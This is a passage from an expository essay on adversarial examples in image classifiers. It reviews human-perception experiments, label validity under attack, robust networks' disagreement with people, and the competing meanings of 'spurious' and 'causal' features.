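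In a simple model, a viewer's impression of how well a picture fits each class varies from moment to moment, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. If the perturbation adds 0.07 units of "cat", a viewer comparing the original and perturbed pictures will choose the perturbed one as more cat-like 52% of the time.

| What the viewer does | Chance of choosing "cat" or the more cat-like version, before | After adding 0.07 units |
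|---|---|---|
| Compares two versions of the same omelette | 50% | 52% |
| Labels an omelette, with "omelette" five units ahead | 0.020% | 0.025% |
| Labels a blurred animal, with "cat" and "dog" level | 50% | 52% |

The same influence on perception hardly changes the omelette's label but has a measurable effect on the label of the blurred animal. If five annotators voted on the animal, the chance of a majority for "cat" would rise from 50% to about 54%. A perturbation could therefore affect the labels of ambiguous pictures in a dataset and almost no others.

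Veerabadran and colleagues also tested single pictures. People made relatively few mistakes with perturbations of up to 16. With perturbations of 32 and no time limit, they confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of cases, compared with 8.9% when the perturbation was flipped. The researchers suggest that the larger perturbation may have hidden parts of the picture that people needed. But an edit that changes people's answer changes the label, whether it adds signs of a dog or hides signs of a cat.

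By the strict definition, these perturbations changed causal features, because they changed the probability of some answers. But the effect in a direct comparison was only 2 percentage points, which is very small compared with a network changing its answer completely. The perturbed patterns do affect human perception, even though they have almost no effect on how people label clear pictures.

### Better guides to human mistakes

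Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks have a much larger effect. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each, with no interrupting pattern afterwards. People then chose from nine classes, such as dog, frog, bird and crab. The researchers made the perturbations with four networks of the same type, one trained in the ordinary way and three trained to resist attacks of different strengths.

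Their main limit on the total size of a change (the square root of the summed squares) was 30, with colour values from 0 to 1. A picture had 150,528 values, so this corresponds to a typical change of:

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale

If an attacker instead changed every value by 8, the total would be about 12. The changes were therefore larger than in standard tests, but much smaller than the difference between two unrelated photographs, which is typically about 130. Random changes of size 30 did not stop people from recognising the objects.

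At this size, perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from the most effective robust network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original class. When the researchers targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same size limit, had no such effect, so the robust network's perturbations were a much more efficient way to make a picture look like something else.

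In follow-up tests, the results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so they do not depend on an extremely brief glimpse. The results partly support the suggestion that people are vulnerable to perturbations that cannot be found using ordinary networks. However, people were harder to fool than a second robust network, even though it was trained to resist attacks. They needed about twice as large a change to be misled equally often.

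The three experiments measured different things:

| Experiment | People | Viewing time | Task | Size of change, out of 255 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* | 38 | 63 or 71 ms | Name one picture, two options | Up to 32 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with a flipped perturbation |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | About 390 per experiment | Unlimited | Choose between two versions | Up to 2 (smallest tested) | 52% chose the predicted version |
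| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 | 200 ms | Name one picture, nine options | Typically about 20 | About 90% of answers differed from the original class |

The perturbations of Gaziv and colleagues changed what people saw, so they do not meet the usual definition of an adversarial example, which requires people's answers to stay the same. Whether a perturbation of a given size preserves the label depends on the network used to make it. Changing patterns that barely matter to people can reverse an ordinary network's answer, so the attacked picture can usually keep its label. Fooling a robust network may require changing patterns that people also respond to, and then the original label may be wrong.

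### When the inherited label no longer fits

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found such wrong labels in the standard test on CIFAR-10. A network they had trained correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the usual limit of 8/255. The other 2,629 attacked pictures fooled it. Three members of the team, working at their own pace, tried to name the object in each of these.

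People were right about 64% of the time on attacked pictures that the network got wrong. The researchers assumed that people would correctly name all 7,371 attacked pictures that the network got right, which gives people an estimated total accuracy of 90.46%. By this estimate, people also fail on about a tenth of the attacked pictures.

The researchers then used the answers of the three people and the language model GPT-4 to judge which pictures were "invalid", meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of them, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, an attacked picture of a horse looked like a dog.

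The standard test counts the network's answer "dog" as an error because the inherited label is still "horse". If the test used people's new answers for these pictures, about 280 errors would count as correct answers, and the network's score would rise from 73.7% to about 76.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues instead propose removing all invalid pictures, which raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimated score for people to 96.46%.

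These figures come from only three people, all of whom worked on the project. The 90% estimate could also be too high or too low for other reasons.

The attack caused only some of the errors. The same people also misnamed about a tenth of the original versions of the 2,629 pictures. They were about 25 percentage points more accurate on the originals than on the attacked versions, which suggests that the attack accounts for roughly two thirds of their errors on the attacked versions. The comparison is imperfect because they saw each original after its attacked version and may have learned from seeing the picture twice.

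On the other hand, nobody checked the 7,371 pictures that the network got right. An attack could have made some of them look like another class to people without changing the network's answer, as happened with the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. The 90.46% figure counts all of these pictures as correct for people, so it could be too high. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the result does not measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool people.

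Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar limit by a separate calculation. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated from the results to predict that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power. The agreement is suggestive, but the extrapolation goes far beyond the networks they trained, and the human estimate could easily be off by several points.

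Progress on this test has nearly stopped. In April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues was still first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended networks, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, also lists it first. Bunzel reports a highest score of 75.28%, from a modified version of the same network, but its accuracy falls to 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. None of the 98 models in Bunzel's comparison is newer than 2024.

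The best network is 26 points short of a perfect score, but about 16 points behind people if they would reach about 90%. Most of its errors are on pictures that people can recognise, so wrong inherited labels explain some of the errors but not most of them.

They may also affect training, as Addepalli and colleagues suspected for larger perturbations. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the weaker attack used in adversarial training already makes a picture of a horse look partly like a dog, though they did not measure how often this happens.

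### Robust networks disagree with people too

Perturbations made with robust networks can change what people see, but this does not show that robust features are the features people use. A network can share some of people's features and still classify many pictures differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for such pictures.

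They used four robust networks trained on ImageNet. For each picture, they chose two of the networks and two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A search procedure then adjusted the input to an image generator until one network confidently classified the picture as "lion" and the other as "race car". Using a generator kept the results more like photographs than changing the pixels directly would have. The final set had 1,008 pictures, split equally among the six possible pairs of networks.

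Sixty people each judged 168 pictures with no time limit, and ten people saw each picture. They chose between the two classes that the networks had given and said how confident they were. The researchers compared each network with people on the 504 pictures made using that network.

| What predicts a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
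| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other people who saw the picture | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The four networks' average agreement with viewers had to be about 50%, however well they matched people in general, so it isn't evidence that they do no better than chance. On each picture, the two networks in a pair gave opposite answers and the viewer had to choose one of them, so exactly one network agreed with the viewer each time. If one network agreed with 70% of the choices for its pair, the other must have agreed with 30%.

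Four networks that nearly always agreed with people would still average 50% in this test, because the search keeps only pictures on which two of them disagree. The average does not measure how rare such pictures are.

The individual scores could have differed, though. In simulations, Reznik and colleagues found that if one network matched the average viewer's preferences, it would score between 85% and 88%, and the other three would have to average about 38%. The actual scores therefore show that none of the four is much closer to people than the others, and that each can be made to give many confident answers that people reject. This was true even for pictures on which all ten viewers agreed.

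Another 17 robust networks provide a cleaner comparison, because they had no part in making or selecting the pictures and nothing in the design forced their average towards 50%. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks' agreement exceeded chance by a little over half as much as people's agreement with one another did. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%.

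These networks agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with people, at 67.2%. So each seems to have its own peculiarities, rather than sharing with the others one "robust" way of classifying pictures that differs from the human way.

The 67.3% figure still does not apply to ordinary photographs, because the researchers looked for pictures on which robust networks disagree. It also does not show that adversarial training fails to make networks more human-like, because the comparison included no ordinary networks. Reznik and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on simpler images, in which people usually agreed with a robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Robust features may therefore be closer to the ones people use without being the same.

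Part of the explanation is that adversarial training deals only with slight changes to training pictures. It does not teach a network to tell a lion from a race car in pictures that are very unlike any photograph. People made this distinction fairly consistently, but the training data gave the networks little information about how to make it.

### Where attacks fall, and which networks resist them

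In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared attacks with maps of the parts of a picture that people find useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. They attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, looking for the smallest change to each picture that altered the network's answer. They then scored how closely the pattern of changes matched the human map, with 1 meaning that the attack changed the most important places most and 0 meaning that there was no relation.

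Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet needed larger changes to be fooled, but the attacks on them matched the human maps less well. The most accurate network, at 89.6%, had a match score of −0.15, while one with 79.0% accuracy had a score of 0.38. Adversarially trained networks resisted large changes and had moderate scores, but were relatively inaccurate.

Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to rely on the parts that people had marked. Attacks on these networks matched the maps better than attacks on any of the others. For example, they distorted a monkey's face and left the background alone. The changes needed to fool one such network were about 60% as large as those needed to fool an adversarially trained network of the same type, but it was 14% more accurate on ordinary pictures. This suggests that a network can become harder to fool by learning where people look for evidence,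 without losing accuracy.

But the maps show where people find useful features, not what those features are. An attack that changed many pixels in a monkey's face would score high even if the face stayed just as recognisable. Linsley and colleagues expect that attacks on important parts would affect people too, but they did not show the attacked pictures to anyone, so we don't know whether the attacks changed features that the editing test would count as causal.

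If robustness came from using human features, more humanlike networks should be harder to fool. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested this with 118 networks and 106 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, others compare its answers with people's, and the rest measure how well it handles difficult images.

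The average scores predicted robustness poorly. Similarity to brain activity accounted for at most 13% of the differences in robustness between networks. Similarity to people's answers accounted for 7.1%, and only for the smallest perturbations. At larger perturbations, many benchmarks based on people's answers were negatively related to robustness. The largest perturbation was only 1/255, so the networks might rank differently at 8/255.

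A few benchmarks did much better, and several of them use pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks that relied on shape in these pictures tended to be more robust. A higher score on these benchmarks means more reliance on shape, although Hoak and colleagues sometimes describe the result as a preference for texture. With 106 benchmarks, some strong correlations could arise by chance, but this one fits the earlier example of a network that is easy to fool because it relies on fur instead of shape.

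The weak averages make sense if "human-like" covers many separate abilities. A network may make the same mistakes as people on blurred photographs and still react to faint textures that people ignore.

### Different questions, different viewers

The answer options that researchers offer can create agreement between people and networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often anticipate the labels networks give to adversarial images, including ones that look like television static. It concludes that people and networks give weight to at least some of the same features, or can do so.

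*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much agreement there is. In its experiments, agreement was weak and varied greatly across people and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on simple features such as colour. For instance, someone choosing between "basketball" and "refrigerator" for an orange pattern will probably choose "basketball", but may not if "pumpkin" is also an option. When the researchers controlled for the options and the choice of images, agreement fell almost to chance.

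Both results can be true. The colour of the pattern affects the answer when only one option is orange. It may have no effect when all the options are orange, or when people can say they see no object. So colour can be a causal feature of the answers to one question but not another, even when the picture and the viewer are the same.

The choice of viewers also matters. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, two people who saw the same picture gave different answers almost a fifth of the time. "Human perception" in these experiments therefore means the perception of a particular group, usually averaged across its members.

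Whether people use a feature is a matter of degree. For a given edit and a given answer, the effect is:

P(answer | edited picture) − P(answer | original picture)

Both probabilities depend on who views the image, for how long, and which options they are given. The effect can be close to zero for one group of viewers and large for another. The average effect can also be small because the edit strongly changes responses to a few ambiguous pictures and has no effect on responses to the rest.

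The conditions that matter for an annotation label are the ones the annotators worked under. A worker checking a page of search results for Burmese cats probably looked at each picture for longer than 63 milliseconds, but less closely than someone comparing two versions of an omelette. The worker could also reject a picture, which people in most of these experiments could not do. To find out whether a faint pattern affected ImageNet's labels, researchers would have to add the pattern to the pictures and repeat the annotation task.

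## What researchers mean by "spurious" and "non-causal"

In statistics, a spurious correlation arises by coincidence or because something else affects both variables, so "spurious" means roughly the same as "non-causal". Researchers who work on classifiers use both words for features they want a network to ignore. But most explain "spurious" without mentioning causes, and what they mean by it can differ a lot from the editing test.

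### Reasons for calling a correlation spurious

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how papers justify calling a correlation "spurious". They searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and retrieved 713 machine learning papers, some about images and others about language. They kept the 49 relevant papers from a random sample of 200 and added 16 found through the bibliographies. Both read the 65 papers separately and noted why each paper treated certain correlations as undesirable. They then compared notes and settled on four kinds of reason, which they call frames. They applied the frames to the other 513 papers and found 222 more relevant ones, for a total of 287.

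| Frame | A correlation is spurious if | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | It does not hold in new data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Using it does social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | A person would not use it for the task | 53 | 18% |
| (Causal definition) | It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could give several reasons.

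Sometimes all four frames lead to the same verdict. Bell and Wang describe a network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to rely on a metal token, which technicians place on the patient in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, it would mislead the network at a new hospital, no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from it, and a patient could be harmed by a resulting misdiagnosis.

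Other correlations are spurious in one sense but not another. The tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it will still hold next year and someone could use it to predict the tides. Mentions of minority groups are correlated with online abuse, and this correlation is also stable. But a filter that relies on it will remove harmless posts by or about those groups, so the correlation is spurious in the sense of harmfulness but not generalizability.

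A single paper can use "spurious" in several senses. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for dealing with the problem, begins with the statistical sense, "correlations that do not imply causation". It also calls the features "non-essential", which is a judgment about relevance, and explains that their correlations with the label tend to change when the data change, which is about generalizability. Its formal definition, which doesn't mention causes, describes a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label and says that the same attribute can occur with several labels. Presumably "non-predictive" means that the attribute doesn't settle what the label is, since a network would not learn to use an attribute that was unrelated to the label in the training data. Occurring with several labels can't be enough to make an attribute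 spurious, since oranges and basketballs are both round.

### What the counts can show

The survey is good evidence of the reasons authors give in print, but weaker evidence of what they mean by "spurious". Bell and Wang note that papers often define the word loosely and use one of the frames to explain why the problem matters. An author who writes that spurious correlations fail on new data may be defining them that way, or may have the statistical definition in mind and be describing a consequence. For example, Bell and Wang quote *Invariant Risk Minimization* to illustrate generalizability, because it calls a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. But that paper's whole approach is causal. The 4% may therefore underestimate how many authors are thinking of causes.

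Bell and Wang did not search for "non-causal", so their figures describe authors who write "spurious" or "shortcut". Authors who blame adversarial examples on non-causal features may well define their terms differently, and the survey provides little evidence about them.

Finally, counting papers cannot show whether the frames pick out the same features, or which usage is best. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends more on what a developer wants from a model than on the data. Their point about generalizability supports this, because no correlation holds in every possible dataset. An author who says that a feature "does not generalize" therefore needs to say which new data they mean, and few do. A background that is reliable in photographs from another city may be unreliable in photographs from another continent.

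### People use backgrounds too

The background of a photograph is the standard example of a spurious feature. Ye and colleagues list it first among their non-essential features, before texture and secondary objects. People also use backgrounds to recognise objects, yet most would say that a network that recognises cows by their pasture has learned the wrong thing.

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, measured how much context affects object recognition. They used 2,259 photographs of everyday scenes and recruited 80 people for each of ten experiments. A box first showed each viewer where the object would appear. The photograph then appeared for 200 milliseconds in most of the experiments, and the viewer typed one word for the object. An answer counted as correct if it matched what other people had typed with unlimited time to view the whole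 photograph.

Viewers correctly named 14% of the smallest objects, 16 to 32 pixels across, when they saw them without their surroundings. With the whole photograph visible, they named about 66%, or 4.7 times as many. For the largest objects, at least 224 pixels across, accuracy was 67% without the surroundings and only 1.1 times as high with them. The researchers also pasted objects into other photographs. Viewers did worse when the background belonged with a different kind of object than when they saw the object alone.

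Backgrounds can also affect how people name large objects. In *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013) showed 12 people pictures for 80 milliseconds each, such as a priest in a church or on a football field. People named 77.4% of the objects correctly on a fitting background and 56.0% on an unfitting one. Colour might have caused part of this difference, since a priest's robes can match the church wall. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 14 people, using grey pictures and pairs of objects with similar shapes, such as a streetlight and a living-room lamp. The difference was smaller, with 63.0% named correctly on a fitting background and 49.7% on an unfitting one.

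By the editing test, then, the background is sometimes a causal feature of a viewer's answer. A simple calculation shows why it matters so much more for small objects. Suppose a viewer has to decide between a computer mouse and a bar of soap. On a desk a mouse is 20 times as likely as soap, and in a bathroom soap is 20 times as likely as a mouse. The viewer multiplies these odds by how much better the object itself fits a mouse than soap:

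odds of "mouse" = odds from the scene × odds from the object

| What the object looks like | Odds from the object | Chance of "mouse" on a desk | Chance of "mouse" in a bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small grey blob | 1 to 1 | 95% | 5% |
| A clear mouse with buttons | 10,000 to 1 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The viewer follows the same rule in both rows, but changing the background reverses the answer for the blob and hardly affects it for the clear mouse.

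Annotators usually have more than 200 milliseconds to look at an image, so backgrounds probably changed few labels of large, clear objects. Backgrounds may have mattered more for CIFAR-10, where images are only 32 pixels wide. More time does not always help, since ImageNet's later annotators could recognise one tiny sock only from context.

The experiments also suggest that people rely on the broad layout of a background scene. In the study by Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, moderately blurred surroundings helped as much as sharp ones. Cutting the picture into 16 or 64 pieces and shuffling them reduced the benefit. When the researchers replaced the surroundings with a texture that had similar fine detail but no recognisable scene, accuracy was slightly lower than for the object alone. An adversarial perturbation of 8/255 leaves the layout intact, so it is unlikely to affect people through the background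 in this way.

How much a background matters also depends on the viewer's expectations. In *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, Markov and Võ (2025) asked people to report details such as how far open a laptop had been. Errors were slightly larger when the object appeared in an unsuitable scene. The researchers' division of scenes into suitable and unsuitable accounted for 0.2% of the variation in errors, while each viewer's rating of how well the object fitted the scene accounted for 0.6%. Both effects are tiny, but they suggest that the same background can influence one annotator more than another.

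### Part of the object, or the reason it is there

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines a "core" feature as one that is always part of the object, and a "spurious" feature as one that is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it. Under this definition, a background that often appears with an object is spurious even when it affects how people label the image.

To sort features this way, the researchers took an adversarially trained network and chose the five internal features that contributed most to each of 232 ImageNet classes. For each of these 1,160 features, five workers looked at the pictures that activated it most strongly, with the relevant areas highlighted, and said whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, the workers placed 160 features outside the main object, including fingers for "band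 aid", food for "plate" and flowers for "butterfly".

Singla and Feizi then added noise to the highlighted areas and tested ordinary networks. One network recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on spurious areas such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core areas such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6 points. This was an extreme case. On average, noise on core and spurious areas lowered the accuracy of four ordinary networks by similar amounts.

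The workers judged where a feature was, but were not asked whether they would use it to label the image. For the class "space bar", they counted the surrounding keys as spurious. But without the rest of the keyboard, a space bar is a long blank strip that many people would probably not recognise. Removing the other keys could therefore change an annotator's label, in which case the keys would be a causal feature of the label even though they are spurious to the object.

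Oddly, the definition also seems to count even the faintest details of a cat's fur as core, because the fur is part of the cat. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, list texture as non-essential. We can learn little about such details from Singla and Feizi's experiment, because adversarial training makes networks less likely to use them.

*Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016) uses "causal" in another sense. In a photograph of a car crossing a bridge, the car would not be there without the bridge, but the bridge would still be there without the car, so the presence of the bridge is a cause of the presence of the car. The paper calls a feature causal if it causes the object to be in the scene, as asphalt does for cars, and anticausal if the object's presence causes the feature, as with a car's wheels and shadow. It contrasts this with the work of Chalupka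 and colleagues, who asked which changes to the pixels would change the label.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues could not test causes by removing objects such as bridges from real scenes, so they looked for statistical traces of causal direction. They trained a network on artificial pairs of causes and effects, and it then identified the cause in 79% of real pairs from other fields. They applied it to 512 image features and 20 kinds of object. For every kind of object, the features it rated most anticausal responded more to the object itself than the features it rated most causal did. The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at about one in a million, but that figure assumes the 20 results are independent, and they all use the same 512 features. The researchers found no consistent link between causal features and the background, which makes sense because a background can contain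 both causes of an object's presence, such as the road a car arrives on, and effects of it, such as the car's shadow.

In this sense of "causal", a network that used only causal features would recognise cars by the asphalt and ignore their wheels. People who call for classifiers based on causal features usually want a network to use the wheels and ignore the asphalt.

The table compares these meanings. Human-likeness has no row because it mostly matches the editing test. The entries for shape and texture in the last row extend the paper's examples of wheels and shadows.

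| Meaning | Background | Imperceptible texture | Object's shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing it changes the annotator's answer | Causal if the object is small or unclear | Barely causal, if at all, in clear pictures | Causal |
| It is part of the object | Spurious | Core if it is on the object | Core |
| It predicts the label in new data | Spurious if the object turns up in new places | Depends on where the texture comes from | Usually not spurious |
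| Using it does harm | Depends on what the classifier is for | Spurious if attackers can exploit it | Usually not spurious |
| It brings the object into the scene | Causal for a road, anticausal for a car's shadow | Anticausal if the object produces it | Anticausal |

The background and the imperceptible texture differ in every row except where both depend on the circumstances. Ye and colleagues nevertheless name reliance on spurious correlations as a major cause of both adversarial examples and failures on new data.

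### Should human perception be the standard?

Many researchers want networks to use the features that people use. Bell and Wang quote Geirhos and colleagues (2020), who wrote that a rule based only on texture "clearly fails to capture the task of object recognition" as people understand it. Others have proposed using people's common-sense knowledge of causes to make models more robust.

There is a good argument for this when the labels are annotation labels. The training images alone cannot determine which rule a network should learn, so developers need another standard for pictures unlike those in the dataset. The annotators' answers are an obvious choice, because the network is supposed to predict them. If a network answers "dog" where every annotator would say "cat", it has failed at that task, however well its rule works on ordinary photographs.

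Bell and Wang object that there is no single human way of seeing for a network to copy. Most research on perception has studied people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about vision differ substantially in other societies. We also don't know enough about how people recognise objects to say whether a network does it the same way. Bell and Wang argue that without that knowledge, almost any rule could be called human-like or spurious.

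Defenders of the human standard can reply that they don't need a complete theory of vision, because they can show an edited picture to the people whose labels they want to predict and record the answers. People who disagree about unclear pictures can still agree about a clear photograph of a cat. This reply supports judging a network by the answers people give, but it does not support the stronger demand that the network also reach those answers the way people do.

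Bell and Wang also point out that we often want models to do better than people or to avoid their biases. A network that finds signs of disease no doctor can see would fail a test of human-likeness, even though it could help patients. In the experiments on backgrounds, people who only glimpsed a picture named fewer objects correctly when the setting was unusual, such as a priest on a football field. A network that did the same would be human-like, but it would make the same kind of mistake as one that fails to recognise a cow on a beach.

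The best reply is that developers can choose better human judgments to copy, such as those of experts with plenty of time, or use the result of a biopsy or another test when one is available. But many ordinary photographs have no such test, so when a network disagrees with people, it is hard to tell whether it has detected something they miss or is wrong. Relying on patterns that people cannot see is also risky, because a new camera or an attacker could remove them and nobody looking at the picture would notice.

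The philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that human perception is a sensible starting point but doubts that it should be the final standard. His argument in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* begins with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Define "grue" as green before a certain future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we expect the next ones to be green, and it is hard to say why. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't settle the question, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

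Shape and texture pose a similar problem for a network when they agree in every training picture. W. V. Quine answered Goodman by arguing that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike. Noticing green things helped our ancestors survive, so we have some reason to trust that sense until we learn otherwise. But Quine also expected mature sciences to gradually replace it with whatever categories made their theories most successful. Buckner concludes that features people cannot recognise might also be a sound basis for prediction. This is plausible in principle, since many birds see real ultraviolet markings that people cannot.

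Buckner allows that some useful non-robust features may be artefacts, which are by-products of how an instrument or method processes its input, rather than real patterns in the world. A lens flare in a photograph is a reliable sign of a bright light, for example, but the glowing discs were not in the scene. Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. If we approximate a signal that jumps from 0 to 1 by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump by about 9%, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal's height.

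Artefacts like these can help a network classify new photographs, so researchers cannot tell them from real patterns by accuracy alone. Buckner therefore calls for a theory of the artefacts that neural networks produce. Li and colleagues' results may be a starting point, because patterns that help mainly with one kind of training may be partly a product of that training. But a real pattern might also help with one task and not another.

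Someone who favours the human standard can reply that, until such a theory exists, it is safer to make networks ignore features that people cannot check. Adversarial training does roughly this, though it probably discards some real patterns too. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the label is for. If a network has to predict how annotators would label an altered photograph, a pattern that does not affect them is no use as evidence about the alteration, even if it is a real property of cats. If the network has to identify the animal, the pattern may be good evidence, and we cannot tell whether it comes from the cat, the camera or the network just because people cannot see it.
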